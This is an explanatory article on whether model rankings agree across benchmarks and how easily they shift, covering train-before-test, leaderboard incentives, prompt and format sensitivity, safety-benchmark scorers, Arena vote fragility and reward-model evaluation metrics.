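A 2-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 test became a lead of about 3.4 points on the new one. The models kept their order, although their scores and the gaps between them changed.

Recht and colleagues think scores dropped because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, they got the original ImageNet accuracies back almost exactly. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their models to the old test images, later models, which came after more rounds of tuning, should have lost the most, but they lost the least. Harder images lower every model's score, so much of the error cancels when models are compared.

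ImageNot is a more demanding test. Salaudeen and Hardt built it from noisy web data and tried to make it differ from ImageNet in everything except size. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, they took six well-known designs that had each improved on earlier ImageNet results, trained them on ImageNot, and found similar gains. Hardt reports in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that the designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. Because the models were trained from scratch, this shows that the ranking of the designs carries over, not just the ranking of particular trained models. Six designs can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, although milestone designs are easier to rank than close rivals.

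This is the main evidence for Hardt's view that model rankings carry over from one benchmark to another but scores do not. It also explains why researchers could save compute by trying designs on CIFAR-10 first and scaling up the promising ones to ImageNet, as they often did. The two benchmarks rank models in largely the same order.

### Language models practise for different tests

Everyone who competed on ImageNet trained on the same labelled images. Benchmarks for language models typically provide only the test questions, and developers train on whatever they like, often without disclosing it. Some train on material in the same format as a popular benchmark, which researchers call *training on the test task*. This doesn't require seeing the test questions, usually breaks no rules, and is hard for outsiders to detect. Unlike harder images, it changes only some models' scores, so its effect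 doesn't cancel out when models are compared.

Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student who has crammed can beat a better student who hasn't. You can't tell from the marks alone which student is better.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared the rankings of 61 open models from six families on 24 benchmarks, using Kendall's tau for each of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically disagreed about the order of roughly 24 percent of model pairs. Tests of the same skill were hardly more consistent. Tau averaged 0.54 among language-understanding tests and was 0.55 between two maths tests.

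Near ties account for some of the disagreement between rankings. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known scores. When two models are at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predictions order them correctly 92.1 percent of the time. But Zhang and colleagues compared two question-answering benchmarks, ignoring rank changes within the margin of error, and the rankings still disagreed substantially.

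### Giving every model the same practice

If unequal practice is the problem, the tester can give every model the same practice just before the test. Zhang and colleagues call this *train-before-test*. For each benchmark, they did the following:

1. They took the training examples that come with the benchmark and set some aside for validation.
2. They fine-tuned every model on the rest, going through the examples five times. They did this at three learning rates, which control how much each update changes the model.
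3. They kept the version of each model that did best on the validation examples.
4. They ran that version on the test questions and ranked the models by score.

Over all models and benchmarks, this produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

| Average Kendall's tau | Models as released | After the same practice |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
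| The two maths tests | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Language-understanding tests, with each other | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Language understanding with question answering | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

An average of 0.76 means that two benchmarks rank roughly 12 percent of model pairs in opposite orders, half as many as before. After practice, rankings from tests of different skills agree nearly as well as rankings from tests of the same skill.

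The fine-tuning might have created this agreement rather than revealed it, for example by favouring models that are easy to fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues checked this with *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, using text from 2025 that none of the models could have trained on. For models without instruction training, perplexity rankings before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78, so the agreement largely reflects differences between the models that already existed. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51. The team expected this because instruction training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

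They also found that after practice, a single number per model could account for 86 percent of the variation in scores across the 24 benchmarks, up from 70 percent before. Among the Qwen models alone, it could account for 93 percent after practice. If every benchmark's score rises as this single number rises, all the benchmarks will rank the models in the same order, however different the scores are. Each model's number tends to be higher the more computing power was used to train it.

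The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and it is easy to rank a model below one 200 times its size. This range can't explain the improvement from 0.52 to 0.76, because the models were the same both times. But agreement could well be lower among models that perform similarly, and the study included none near the size of the leading models. Most of the 24 benchmarks are also multiple-choice, and the team left out six others because of oddities during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

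The method also needs training data, which many newer benchmarks don't have, and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial developers don't readily give. Zhang and colleagues blame the developers for the second problem. They accept that fine-tuning makes each benchmark more expensive to run, but argue that testers would need fewer benchmarks if the rankings agreed.

### Practice without training data

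*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) offers a way around the missing data. Wang and Heckel point out that the choice of training data can also distort the results. When they fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from various sources, its accuracy on the MATH500 test differed by more than 16 points depending on the source.

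The method uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers the benchmark's own questions many times and gets a reward whenever an answer matches its most common answer to that question. The second stage doesn't use the correct answers. Using a different question in the first stage changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point.

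To check whether training on the test questions without their answers inflates accuracy on those questions, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was almost the same. A remaining risk is that the training rewards a model for repeating its most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

After this training, the model rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much more closely. The rankings on GSM8K and a close variant of it agreed both before and after. This evidence covers only maths and is much narrower than evidence from 24 benchmarks.

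Wang and Heckel also compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. On the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. Once all the models had been given the same practice, the lead almost disappeared, although models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept their advantage. Much of the apparent progress in reasoning may therefore have come from familiarity with the tests.

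### What if the buyer wants the model as released?

A buyer might still value a 27-point lead, wherever it came from. Suppose model A scores 70 on a company's task as released and 80 after fine-tuning, while model B scores 60 and then 85. A company that will use the model as released should buy A, and one that will fine-tune it first should buy B, but train-before-test would rank B higher for both.

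Zhang and colleagues don't dispute this. They present their method as a measure of potential that complements ordinary testing, which they still recommend for judging whether a model is ready to use. They think potential matters most to people choosing a model to develop further.

They argue that a buyer can't pick the benchmark closest to the intended use and ignore the rest, because even benchmarks for the same skill give contradictory rankings, no benchmark matches a real use exactly, and many companies adapt models before using them.

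The last of these points doesn't apply to a buyer who won't adapt the model. The other two show that ordinary rankings may mislead that buyer, but not that rankings of potential would do better. The high agreement is between one set of fine-tuned models and another, so it doesn't show that a ranking of potential predicts how unmodified models do on a new task, which is what this buyer needs. Also, if the benchmark closely resembles the buyer's task, a model's extra practice is a real advantage, and ignoring it in the ranking would lose useful information.

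### Why developers keep practising

Testing models as released has a further cost, because it gives developers a reason to prepare for the test. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, analyse this as a game. Each developer $i$ has a model of quality $\theta_i$ and chooses an amount of effort $e_i$ to spend on preparing for the benchmark. The tester first gives every model the same amount of practice, $\Delta$, which is zero on an ordinary leaderboard. The score is $v(\theta_i, e_i + \Delta)$, and the developer's payoff is

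$$R_{\text{rank}} - c(e_i),$$

where $R_{\text{rank}}$ is the reward for the model's place on the leaderboard and $c$ is the cost of the effort. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices that no developer could improve on by changing only their own.

Suppose model A would beat model B by 80 to 79 if neither developer prepared for the benchmark. First place is worth £1 million more than second, and B's developer could overtake A by spending £100,000, so it would profit from doing so. A's developer would then profit from preparing too and retaking the lead. B's developer could spend more, but would eventually give up because first place wouldn't be worth the cost. Once B's developer stopped spending, A's developer could stop too. B's developer would then profit from overtaking again, so the two would never settle on amounts of spending that both wanted to keep.

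Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever, for some pair of neighbours on the leaderboard, overtaking costs less than the higher place is worth. In symbols, if $e_r^{\text{req}}$ is the effort that the model in place $r$ needs to pass the one above it, there is no equilibrium when

$$c\big(e_r^{\text{req}}\big) < R_{r-1} - R_r \quad \text{for some } r.$$

If an equilibrium exists, nobody prepares for the test and the ranking is correct. *Leaderboard Incentives* has been described as proving that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but this holds only if the rewards are large enough and overtaking a rival takes little enough effort. These conditions are most likely when scores are close together, as on older tests where all the leading models do well. The theorem also covers only cases where each developer picks a fixed level of effort. There could still be an equilibrium in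 which developers choose their effort at random, and the weaker model would then sometimes win.

Giving every model the same practice makes overtaking harder, because further practice adds less and less to the score. Chen and colleagues estimated the size of this effect using Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. With no shared practice, one of the models needed only 18 training steps, or 144 examples, to move up a place. After 3,000 steps for every model, the easiest overtaking would take 384,668 steps. That number comes from a curve fitted to shorter training runs, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the increase is very large. Once overtaking takes more effort than it is worth for every pair of neighbours, the only equilibrium is for nobody to prepare, and the leaderboard ranks the models by quality.

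The proof makes several assumptions:

- Quality is a single number, and developers know one another's.
- Scores contain no luck.
- Additional effort never gets cheaper and brings diminishing returns.
- A weaker model's disadvantage, measured in the extra effort it needs, doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

Chen and colleagues found support for the assumptions about scores on Winogrande and repeated the experiment on eight other benchmarks. But all the models came from one family, and the experiment used size as a measure of quality. Real leaderboards are noisier, and developers can't be sure how good their rivals' models are.

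"Quality" in this game also means whatever determines the score when everyone has practised equally, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues call potential. A buyer therefore can't use the equilibrium to learn how good a model is as released.

### A library benchmark whose scores don't transfer

Model rankings sometimes carry over even though the scores clearly don't. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) presents a benchmark for library work built from 62,899 documents written by language models. One task is to sort documents into 21 Library of Congress subject classes. To see whether the results apply to real texts, Bommarito repeated the task with passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of free books, and with real catalogue records from the LCSHBench benchmark.

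The scores didn't transfer. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on SHELF scored 0.88 out of 1 on other SHELF documents, but 0.32 on the book passages and 0.41 on the catalogue records. SHELF's artificial text isn't the only reason for the drop, because a classifier trained on the book passages scored 0.21 on the catalogue records, and people wrote both the passages and the records.

Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that a classifier can use. This time, each collection had its own classifiers. The Spearman correlation between the models' order on SHELF and their order on the book passages was 0.87, and for the catalogue records it was 0.77. A library could therefore use SHELF to help choose a model, but not to estimate how many books the model would misclassify.

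This test resembles train-before-test, because every model gets a classifier fitted to the same labelled examples. But the model ranking also carried over in three other subject tasks that involve no fitting, such as finding documents on the same subject, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.95. SHELF's documents are also newer than all the embedding models, so no model could have been trained on them.

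The order even held fairly well for a much harder task. When the same models had to sort the documents into 133 genres instead of 21 subjects, their average score fell from 0.82 to 0.17, but the correlation between the two rankings was 0.82. An early comparison of the first nine models to finish, all of them small, gave a correlation of 0.45, which might have led a developer to conclude that the two tasks need different models.

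The correlations with real texts are uncertain too. The 95 percent confidence interval for the catalogue records runs from 0.43 to 0.96, and the correlation falls from 0.77 to about 0.66 without the three weakest models. All the models have fewer than 600 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Translated tests and local knowledge

Developers often use a machine translation of MMLU to test models in smaller languages. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this gives the same ranking as tests that people wrote in those languages, using 29 models and seven such tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages.

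| Local test | Kendall's tau with translated MMLU | Models shared by the two top fives | Does translated MMLU add information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 | yes |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 | yes |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 5 | yes |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 | yes |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 3 | weak evidence |
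| Estonian exam questions (a smaller set) | 0.72 | 3 | weak evidence |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3 | no clear evidence |

Model rankings carried over well from MMLU to local tests that cover similar material, such as science and medicine. They carried over much less well to tests of facts about Swedish people and events, which MMLU hardly covers. But local content doesn't always reduce agreement. About 95 percent of the Danish citizenship questions depend on local or cultural knowledge, yet that test and translated MMLU rank roughly 91 percent of model pairs in the same order. They agree less well on the top models, and a shortlist of the top five on translated MMLU would miss two of the five best on the Danish test.

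A high tau can also mislead a buyer who is choosing between models of similar size, because large models tend to do better than small ones on almost any test, and these models range from under 1.7 billion parameters to 70 billion or more. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether translated MMLU improves a prediction of the local score that already uses the model's size and its reading ability in the language (last column of the table). For the Estonian school exams, size and reading ability alone explained 95.4 percent of the variation in scores, and translated MMLU added only 2.4 points. For the Swedish exams, it added 12.8 points.

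The weak result for Swedish facts could come from the subject or from the test's format, and the study can't separate the two. This is the only one of the seven tests on which models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and models that are good at one format may not be as good at the other. A multiple-choice test of the same facts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the format.

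## How easily does a benchmark's ranking change?

A benchmark's ranking of the same models can change when the tester changes the questions, the format, the way answers are marked, or the weights of the tasks. Many of these changes only swap models that are about equally good, which matters little. But some move a model from second place to thirteenth, and then the two versions of the test can't be measuring the same thing.

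### New questions

If a tester draws new questions of the same kind, the models that change places are mostly those with nearly equal scores, as the earlier calculation for models with 51 and 49 percent accuracy would suggest. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 20 sets and treated each set as a separate task. They then searched for the weighting of the 20 sets that would most disturb the order of 112 models. The order stayed largely stable because the models rank in much the same order on each random set.

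Near ties are common on older tests. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected published scores for 117 language models and counted how many pairs of models differed by more than 2 percent of the range between the best and worst scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, 91 percent of pairs differed by that much. On GSM8K, an older school maths test, only 62 percent did, although just ten models had reported a score.

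### The same questions in another format

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that the format also matters. It tested 11 models on MMLU with changes that shouldn't affect anyone who knows the answers, such as replacing the labels A, B, C and D with rare symbols. Models moved by up to eight places. With 14,042 questions, each score has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, so luck with the questions can't explain a move that large.

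Alzahrani and colleagues also shuffled the answer options for about 300 questions in three subjects. Nine of the 55 pairs of models changed order, and six of those nine included Yi-6b. Its accuracy fell from 41.3 to 33.0 percent, which moved it from third place to ninth, while the top two models kept their places. Other models of its size were much steadier across all the changes. The researchers suspect that Yi-6b may have overfitted to the benchmark's style, but they couldn't check because its training data isn't public.

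Changing one character in the prompt can change a benchmark's ranking. MMLU prompts usually contain a few solved examples before the real question, separated by a character such as a new line or a comma. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators while keeping everything else the same. The gap in score between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing which separator to use for all of them.

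GPT-4o, a larger model, was no steadier. It scored 79 percent with "@" and 33 percent with "?". But the question mark is an outlier that accounts for more than half of the variance, and GPT-4o's average over all the separators was 69 percent. Telling the model in the prompt which separator to expect is an easy partial remedy, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14 points.

A longer test doesn't fix this problem. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that testers should say what ability they mean to measure, point out that a benchmark samples two things: the questions, and the way of phrasing each one. They write a model's result on question $i$ as

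$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is how well the model does on that question over all the natural ways of asking it, $s(x_i)$ is the shift caused by the phrasing $x_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. Averaging over many questions removes the luck. It removes the shifts only if they cancel out, and they may not if the same team wrote every question in the same style. To average them out, the tester has to ask each question in several ways.

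### Choosing the prompt

Some leaderboards let developers choose part of the format. MTEB, a popular benchmark for embedding models, lets them set the instruction that goes with each text. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) ran six small embedding models on 11 MTEB datasets, with about 40 reasonable prompts for each. Scores typically varied by 2 to 6 percent of their average, but by 30 to 45 percent for a few combinations of model and task.

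If the developer of bge-large had picked the best prompt for each task while the other models kept their default prompts, bge-large would have risen from fifth place to third. If one person gave one model its best prompts and the rest their worst, any of the six models could come first. No public leaderboard works like that, but a company that writes its own comparison could choose prompts this way.

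Most of the models' published scores were higher than their median over the 40 prompts. This can happen without cheating, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. A high score from a well-chosen prompt can still be useful to a buyer. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen note that trying a few prompts can gain up to 10 points with almost no effort, so buyers who plan to do that should compare the models' best scores, while those who will write one prompt and leave it should care more about the average.

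### The rule for marking answers

The same answers can produce different rankings under different marking rules. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) studied 16 systems that turn pictures of pages into text, using OmniDocBench, a benchmark of 1,355 pages. Three standard formulas for comparing a system's text with the correct text gave fairly similar rankings, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.78. Similarly, Jo and Wilson tested seven language models and found that an ability estimate that gives more credit for hard questions generally ranked them in the same order as plain accuracy.

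The file format of the correct text, a detail few people would think to report, mattered far more. OmniDocBench stores this text in both JSON and Markdown. Both versions come from the same annotations, but they divide the page into passages differently. When Afolabi and Lee scored the systems passage by passage, switching between the formats reversed the order of about 32 percent of pairs of systems. When they compared each page as a single piece of text, it reversed 10 percent.

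In the most extreme comparison, GLMOCR fell from second place to thirteenth, while RolmOCR rose from fourteenth to fifth. Passage-by-passage scoring pairs each passage a system produces with one in the correct text. If the system's output and the correct text are divided at different points, the scorer can compare a perfectly read paragraph with the wrong reference and give it a score near zero. The ranking then depends partly on where a system puts its paragraph breaks, which many users don't care about. Nobody has yet established which of the two formats agrees better with people's judgement of the results.

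### Five safety benchmarks

Marking is even harder when there is no correct text to compare answers with. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that test whether a model helps with harmful requests in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. All five base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies. Each has its own prompts and its own scorer, a language model instructed to decide which answers are unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell gave all the prompts to 13 open models and had every scorer judge every answer, which made 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

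The scores themselves depended heavily on the scorer. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer labelled 97 percent of answers unsafe, while the other four scorers labelled between 12 and 45 percent of the same answers unsafe. A scorer that labels nearly every answer unsafe can't separate the models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of the rankings.

The remaining combinations ranked similar models at the extremes. Gemma-2-9B-IT was always among the three safest models, and two models that people had altered to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe. The order in the middle was much less stable. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, ranged over nine positions, and two other specialised models ranged over six. A developer could have found an established benchmark to support a claim that WiroAI-Finance was fairly safe,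 or that it was fairly unsafe.

A span of nine positions may reflect only a small change in behaviour, because middle-ranked models may be bunched closely together. The results for separate kinds of harm are better evidence that the benchmarks measure different things. The average Spearman correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because within a single benchmark the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other harms.

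The scorers seem to disagree about what counts as a privacy violation. If somebody asks how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information and the model explains it in general terms, some scorers count the answer as unsafe, while others do so only if it gives instructions that somebody could follow. Someone who relies on a privacy ranking therefore has to decide whether they are worried about any real explanation or only about usable instructions.

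### Which tasks to include

Many benchmarks combine several tasks, and the winner can depend on which ones the tester includes. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues compared more than 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three rankings. Many of the models were variants of the same basic design, so some of the swaps were probably between near equals.

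An overall ranking can also hide a large weakness. In Afolabi and Lee's study, the system dots.ocr ranked first over all pages but tenth on academic papers. The rankings on academic papers and on research reports had a Kendall's tau of just 0.07, although both types of document consist mostly of dense text.

### How a weak model can change the winner

Testers commonly combine results from several tasks in one of two ways. They either average the scores, or rank the models on each task and average the ranks, which avoids adding up scores on different scales. But with average ranks, the order of two strong models can depend on whether a weak one is included.

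Suppose models A, B and C take five tasks. Each model's score doesn't vary among the first three tasks or between the last two.

| | Score on tasks 1 to 3 | Score on tasks 4 and 5 | Average score | Average rank without C | Average rank with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 72 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 40 | 65 | 50 | | 2.6 |

Without C, A has a better average rank than B because it wins three of the five tasks. Adding C puts B ahead, even though A's and B's scores stay the same. C comes last overall, but it scores between B and A on tasks 4 and 5, which moves A from second to third on those tasks and leaves B's ranks unchanged.

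Averaging the scores avoids this, since A's 72 and B's 70 don't depend on C. But the result depends on the scales, as it did when rewards for helpfulness and safety were added together. If the tester marked tasks 4 and 5 out of 200 instead of 100, B would win 98 to 96.

Adding a model can reverse the order of two others in real benchmarks too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by accuracy, speed and length of answer, and averaged the three ranks. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added a version of Llama-2 that was less accurate than all 15, faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. This moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude-3-Opus down to fifth. They found similar reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects. More accurate models are often slower, so a ranking that combines accuracy and speed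 is harder to keep stable than one that combines several tests of accuracy.

### Why no way of combining rankings is perfect

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting system based on rankings has some flaw of this kind. Zhang and Hardt apply the proof to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three of each, no method can turn every possible set of task rankings into an overall ranking and also meet three conditions:

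- If every task puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B, and not on any other model.

Average ranks violate the last condition, but a majority vote between each pair of models satisfies it. In the example above, A would beat B by three tasks to two whether or not C was included. However, majority votes may not produce a ranking. On MMLU's formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two.

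One condition that rules out such cycles is that the models can be arranged in a line, say from the fastest to the most accurate, so that each measure ranks one point on the line highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on MMLU and found that 41 percent of the combinations met this condition in all 57 subjects. A tester can check for it before deciding how to combine the results.

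### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averaging scores and doesn't say how often problems occur, so Zhang and Hardt also measured the instability of 18 real benchmarks. They found that the more a benchmark's tasks disagree about the models, the more easily its overall ranking changes. They measured disagreement, which they call *diversity*, by

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{n^2(m^3 - m)},$$

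where $n$ is the number of tasks, $m$ is the number of models, $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over all tasks, and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums. Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order. It is close to 1 if the rankings have nothing in common, because every model then ends up with about the same sum.

For benchmarks that average scores, they measured instability by replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This keeps the expected order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They searched for the weights that would change the overall ranking the most. For benchmarks that combine ranks, they searched for the weaker models that would most change the order of the top 20 percent if included.

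The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 among the score-averaging benchmarks. GLUE, whose language tasks are fairly similar, had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst weights reversed 11 percent of its pairs. OpenLLM, which mixes maths problems, science questions and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst weights reversed 54 percent of its pairs. The correlation was 0.61 among the rank-based benchmarks.

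This trade-off is an observed pattern rather than a theorem, though one extreme case is certain, because no choice of weights can change the order if all the tasks rank the models identically. The instability figures describe the worst case, in which a task may lose up to 99 percent of its weight. When every OpenLLM task kept at least half its correct answers, the worst weights reversed 13 percent of model pairs.

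A tester could make a benchmark's ranking perfectly stable by copying one task a hundred times, so stability isn't a good aim in itself. If the tasks measure different abilities, the overall ranking has to depend on how much weight each ability gets. A company that needs a model mostly for maths can give maths more weight, but a public leaderboard uses one set of weights for everyone, so its ranking will be wrong for some readers.

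### How few votes can change the leader?

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions or marking rules. It ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two language models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model. Removing 0.003 percent of the votes changed the leader. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that this was two votes out of 57,477.

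The result mainly shows that the top two models were almost exactly tied. Suppose each had 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Two votes could then change the gap between them by only about 0.004 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so people would have preferred the leader to the runner-up about 50.1 percent of the time. A user loses almost nothing by choosing the slightly worse model. The swap could matter a great deal to the developers, because companies use their Arena rank in marketing.

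Huang and colleagues also chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing two random votes would rarely have the same effect. Rankings from MT-bench were notably harder to change, probably because it uses expert judges and carefully written prompts. Replacing human voters with language models did not consistently make rankings more or less fragile.

Deliberate manipulation is a more serious worry. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that a few hundred fake votes can change the top of Chatbot Arena, and they list selective reporting as another weakness. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and the chance error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 7.7 points too high, slightly more than the 7-point gap between the two best models in Frick and colleagues' Arena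 experiment. Scoring the chosen version only on votes cast after the choice would remove this advantage.

### What does a swap cost?

Shuffling the answer options in MMLU questions changes the ranking in a way that matters to some buyers but not others. Yi-34b comes first of the 11 models with either order of the options, so a buyer who wants the best model is unaffected. A buyer who can only run a model with up to 7 billion parameters would choose Yi-6b based on the original order, where it scores 41.3 percent against 39.0 for Mistral-7b, but would choose Mistral-7b based on the shuffled order, where it scores 40.0 percent against 33.0 for Yi-6b.

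| | Loss if the original order reflects the buyer's use | Loss if the shuffled order does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Yi-6b | 0 | 7.0 points |
| Choose Mistral-7b | 2.3 points | 0 |

These figures are rough because they come from only about 300 questions. But the buyer probably doesn't care about the order of the options, and Mistral-7b is the safer choice because it does about equally well in either order. Neither a single ranking nor a count of the pairs that changed places would have shown this.

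To find out whether a swap in rank is just luck, a tester can run both versions of the benchmark again on new questions. A lucky swap will often disappear. If each version gives the same order as before, they measure different things, and the tester has to decide which matters. Averaging over many variants makes sense when they differ in ways users don't care about, such as the separator or the order of the options, but it would hide what a buyer needs to know when the variants reflect different uses. For example, a publisher that wants to digitise academic papers should use the ranking for academic papers, where dots.ocr comes tenth, and ignore its first place overall.

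## How should ranking agreement be measured?

To measure ranking agreement, a tester has to choose what to rank, which pairs to compare, how much each mistake counts and how to treat ties. These choices can change which proxy comes out best, so the tester should base them on the decision the proxy will be used to make.

### Answers, policies or models

The safest rule is to test a proxy on the kind of thing people will use it to choose between, because a proxy can be good at ranking one kind of thing and bad at ranking another. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the reward model that was the best of nine at ranking chatbots was the worst at ranking pairs of answers.

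Best-of-n chooses between answers to the same prompt, so a suitable test is whether the proxy ranks pairs of such answers correctly. RLHF moves from one policy to another, so the natural test is whether better policies get a higher average reward. This requires policies whose true order is already known. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gets the order from a person. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a version of Kendall's tau, compares the person's ranking of behaviors with the ranking implied by the reward.

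Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, generate the ranked policies automatically. They start from pairs of recorded attempts at a task, each with a preferred attempt by an expert and a rejected one by a weaker policy. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the preferred attempts to estimate how good each action is in each situation, assuming the expert takes over afterwards.
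2. Train a first policy, $\pi_1$, to imitate the rejected attempts.
3. Improve the policy repeatedly by making the better actions more likely,

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{\hat A_k(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $\hat A_k(s,a)$ is the estimated advantage of action $a$ over what the policy usually does in situation $s$, and a larger $\alpha$ means smaller steps.

4. Run all the policies from each recorded starting point, rank them by the reward under test, and compute the Spearman correlation with the order in which step 3 produced them.

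The average of these correlations is the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). The method doesn't require the true reward or any training on the reward being tested. If the estimates in step 1 are exact, each new policy is provably better than the last.

They tested it on rewards whose quality they already knew, in DoorKey, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and in HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal has to run.

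| Reward | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC distinguishes the true reward from the two with an irrelevant bonus, while the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gives both bonus rewards a perfect score. This is partly because the data contained only two groups of attempts, one good and one mediocre, and even a flawed reward can put those in order. The coefficient could have used a longer ranking if somebody had supplied one. A STARC distance had access to the true reward but still did badly on HalfCheetah, where it rated the shaped reward as worse than the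 one with a small irrelevant bonus.

The evidence comes from two simple simulated tasks and a few artificial rewards. PPAC's policies lie on a single path from the weak policy to the expert, so a reward could rank them all correctly and still overrate a policy off that path. Wang and colleagues accept that a high score is reassuring only for behaviour that the recorded attempts cover. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Like Spearman correlation, PPAC ignores the size of the gaps between policies, which can matter in training.

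### Adding bad candidates

The next choice is which candidates to include. Suppose five good candidates have true scores of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and a proxy gives them 81, 84, 82, 80 and 83. The proxy orders only half the pairs correctly, and the candidate it puts first has a true score of 81. Now add five bad candidates with true scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and suppose the proxy scores them all exactly right.

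| Measure | Five good candidates | With five bad ones added |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.00 | 0.999 |
| Regret | 3 | 3 |
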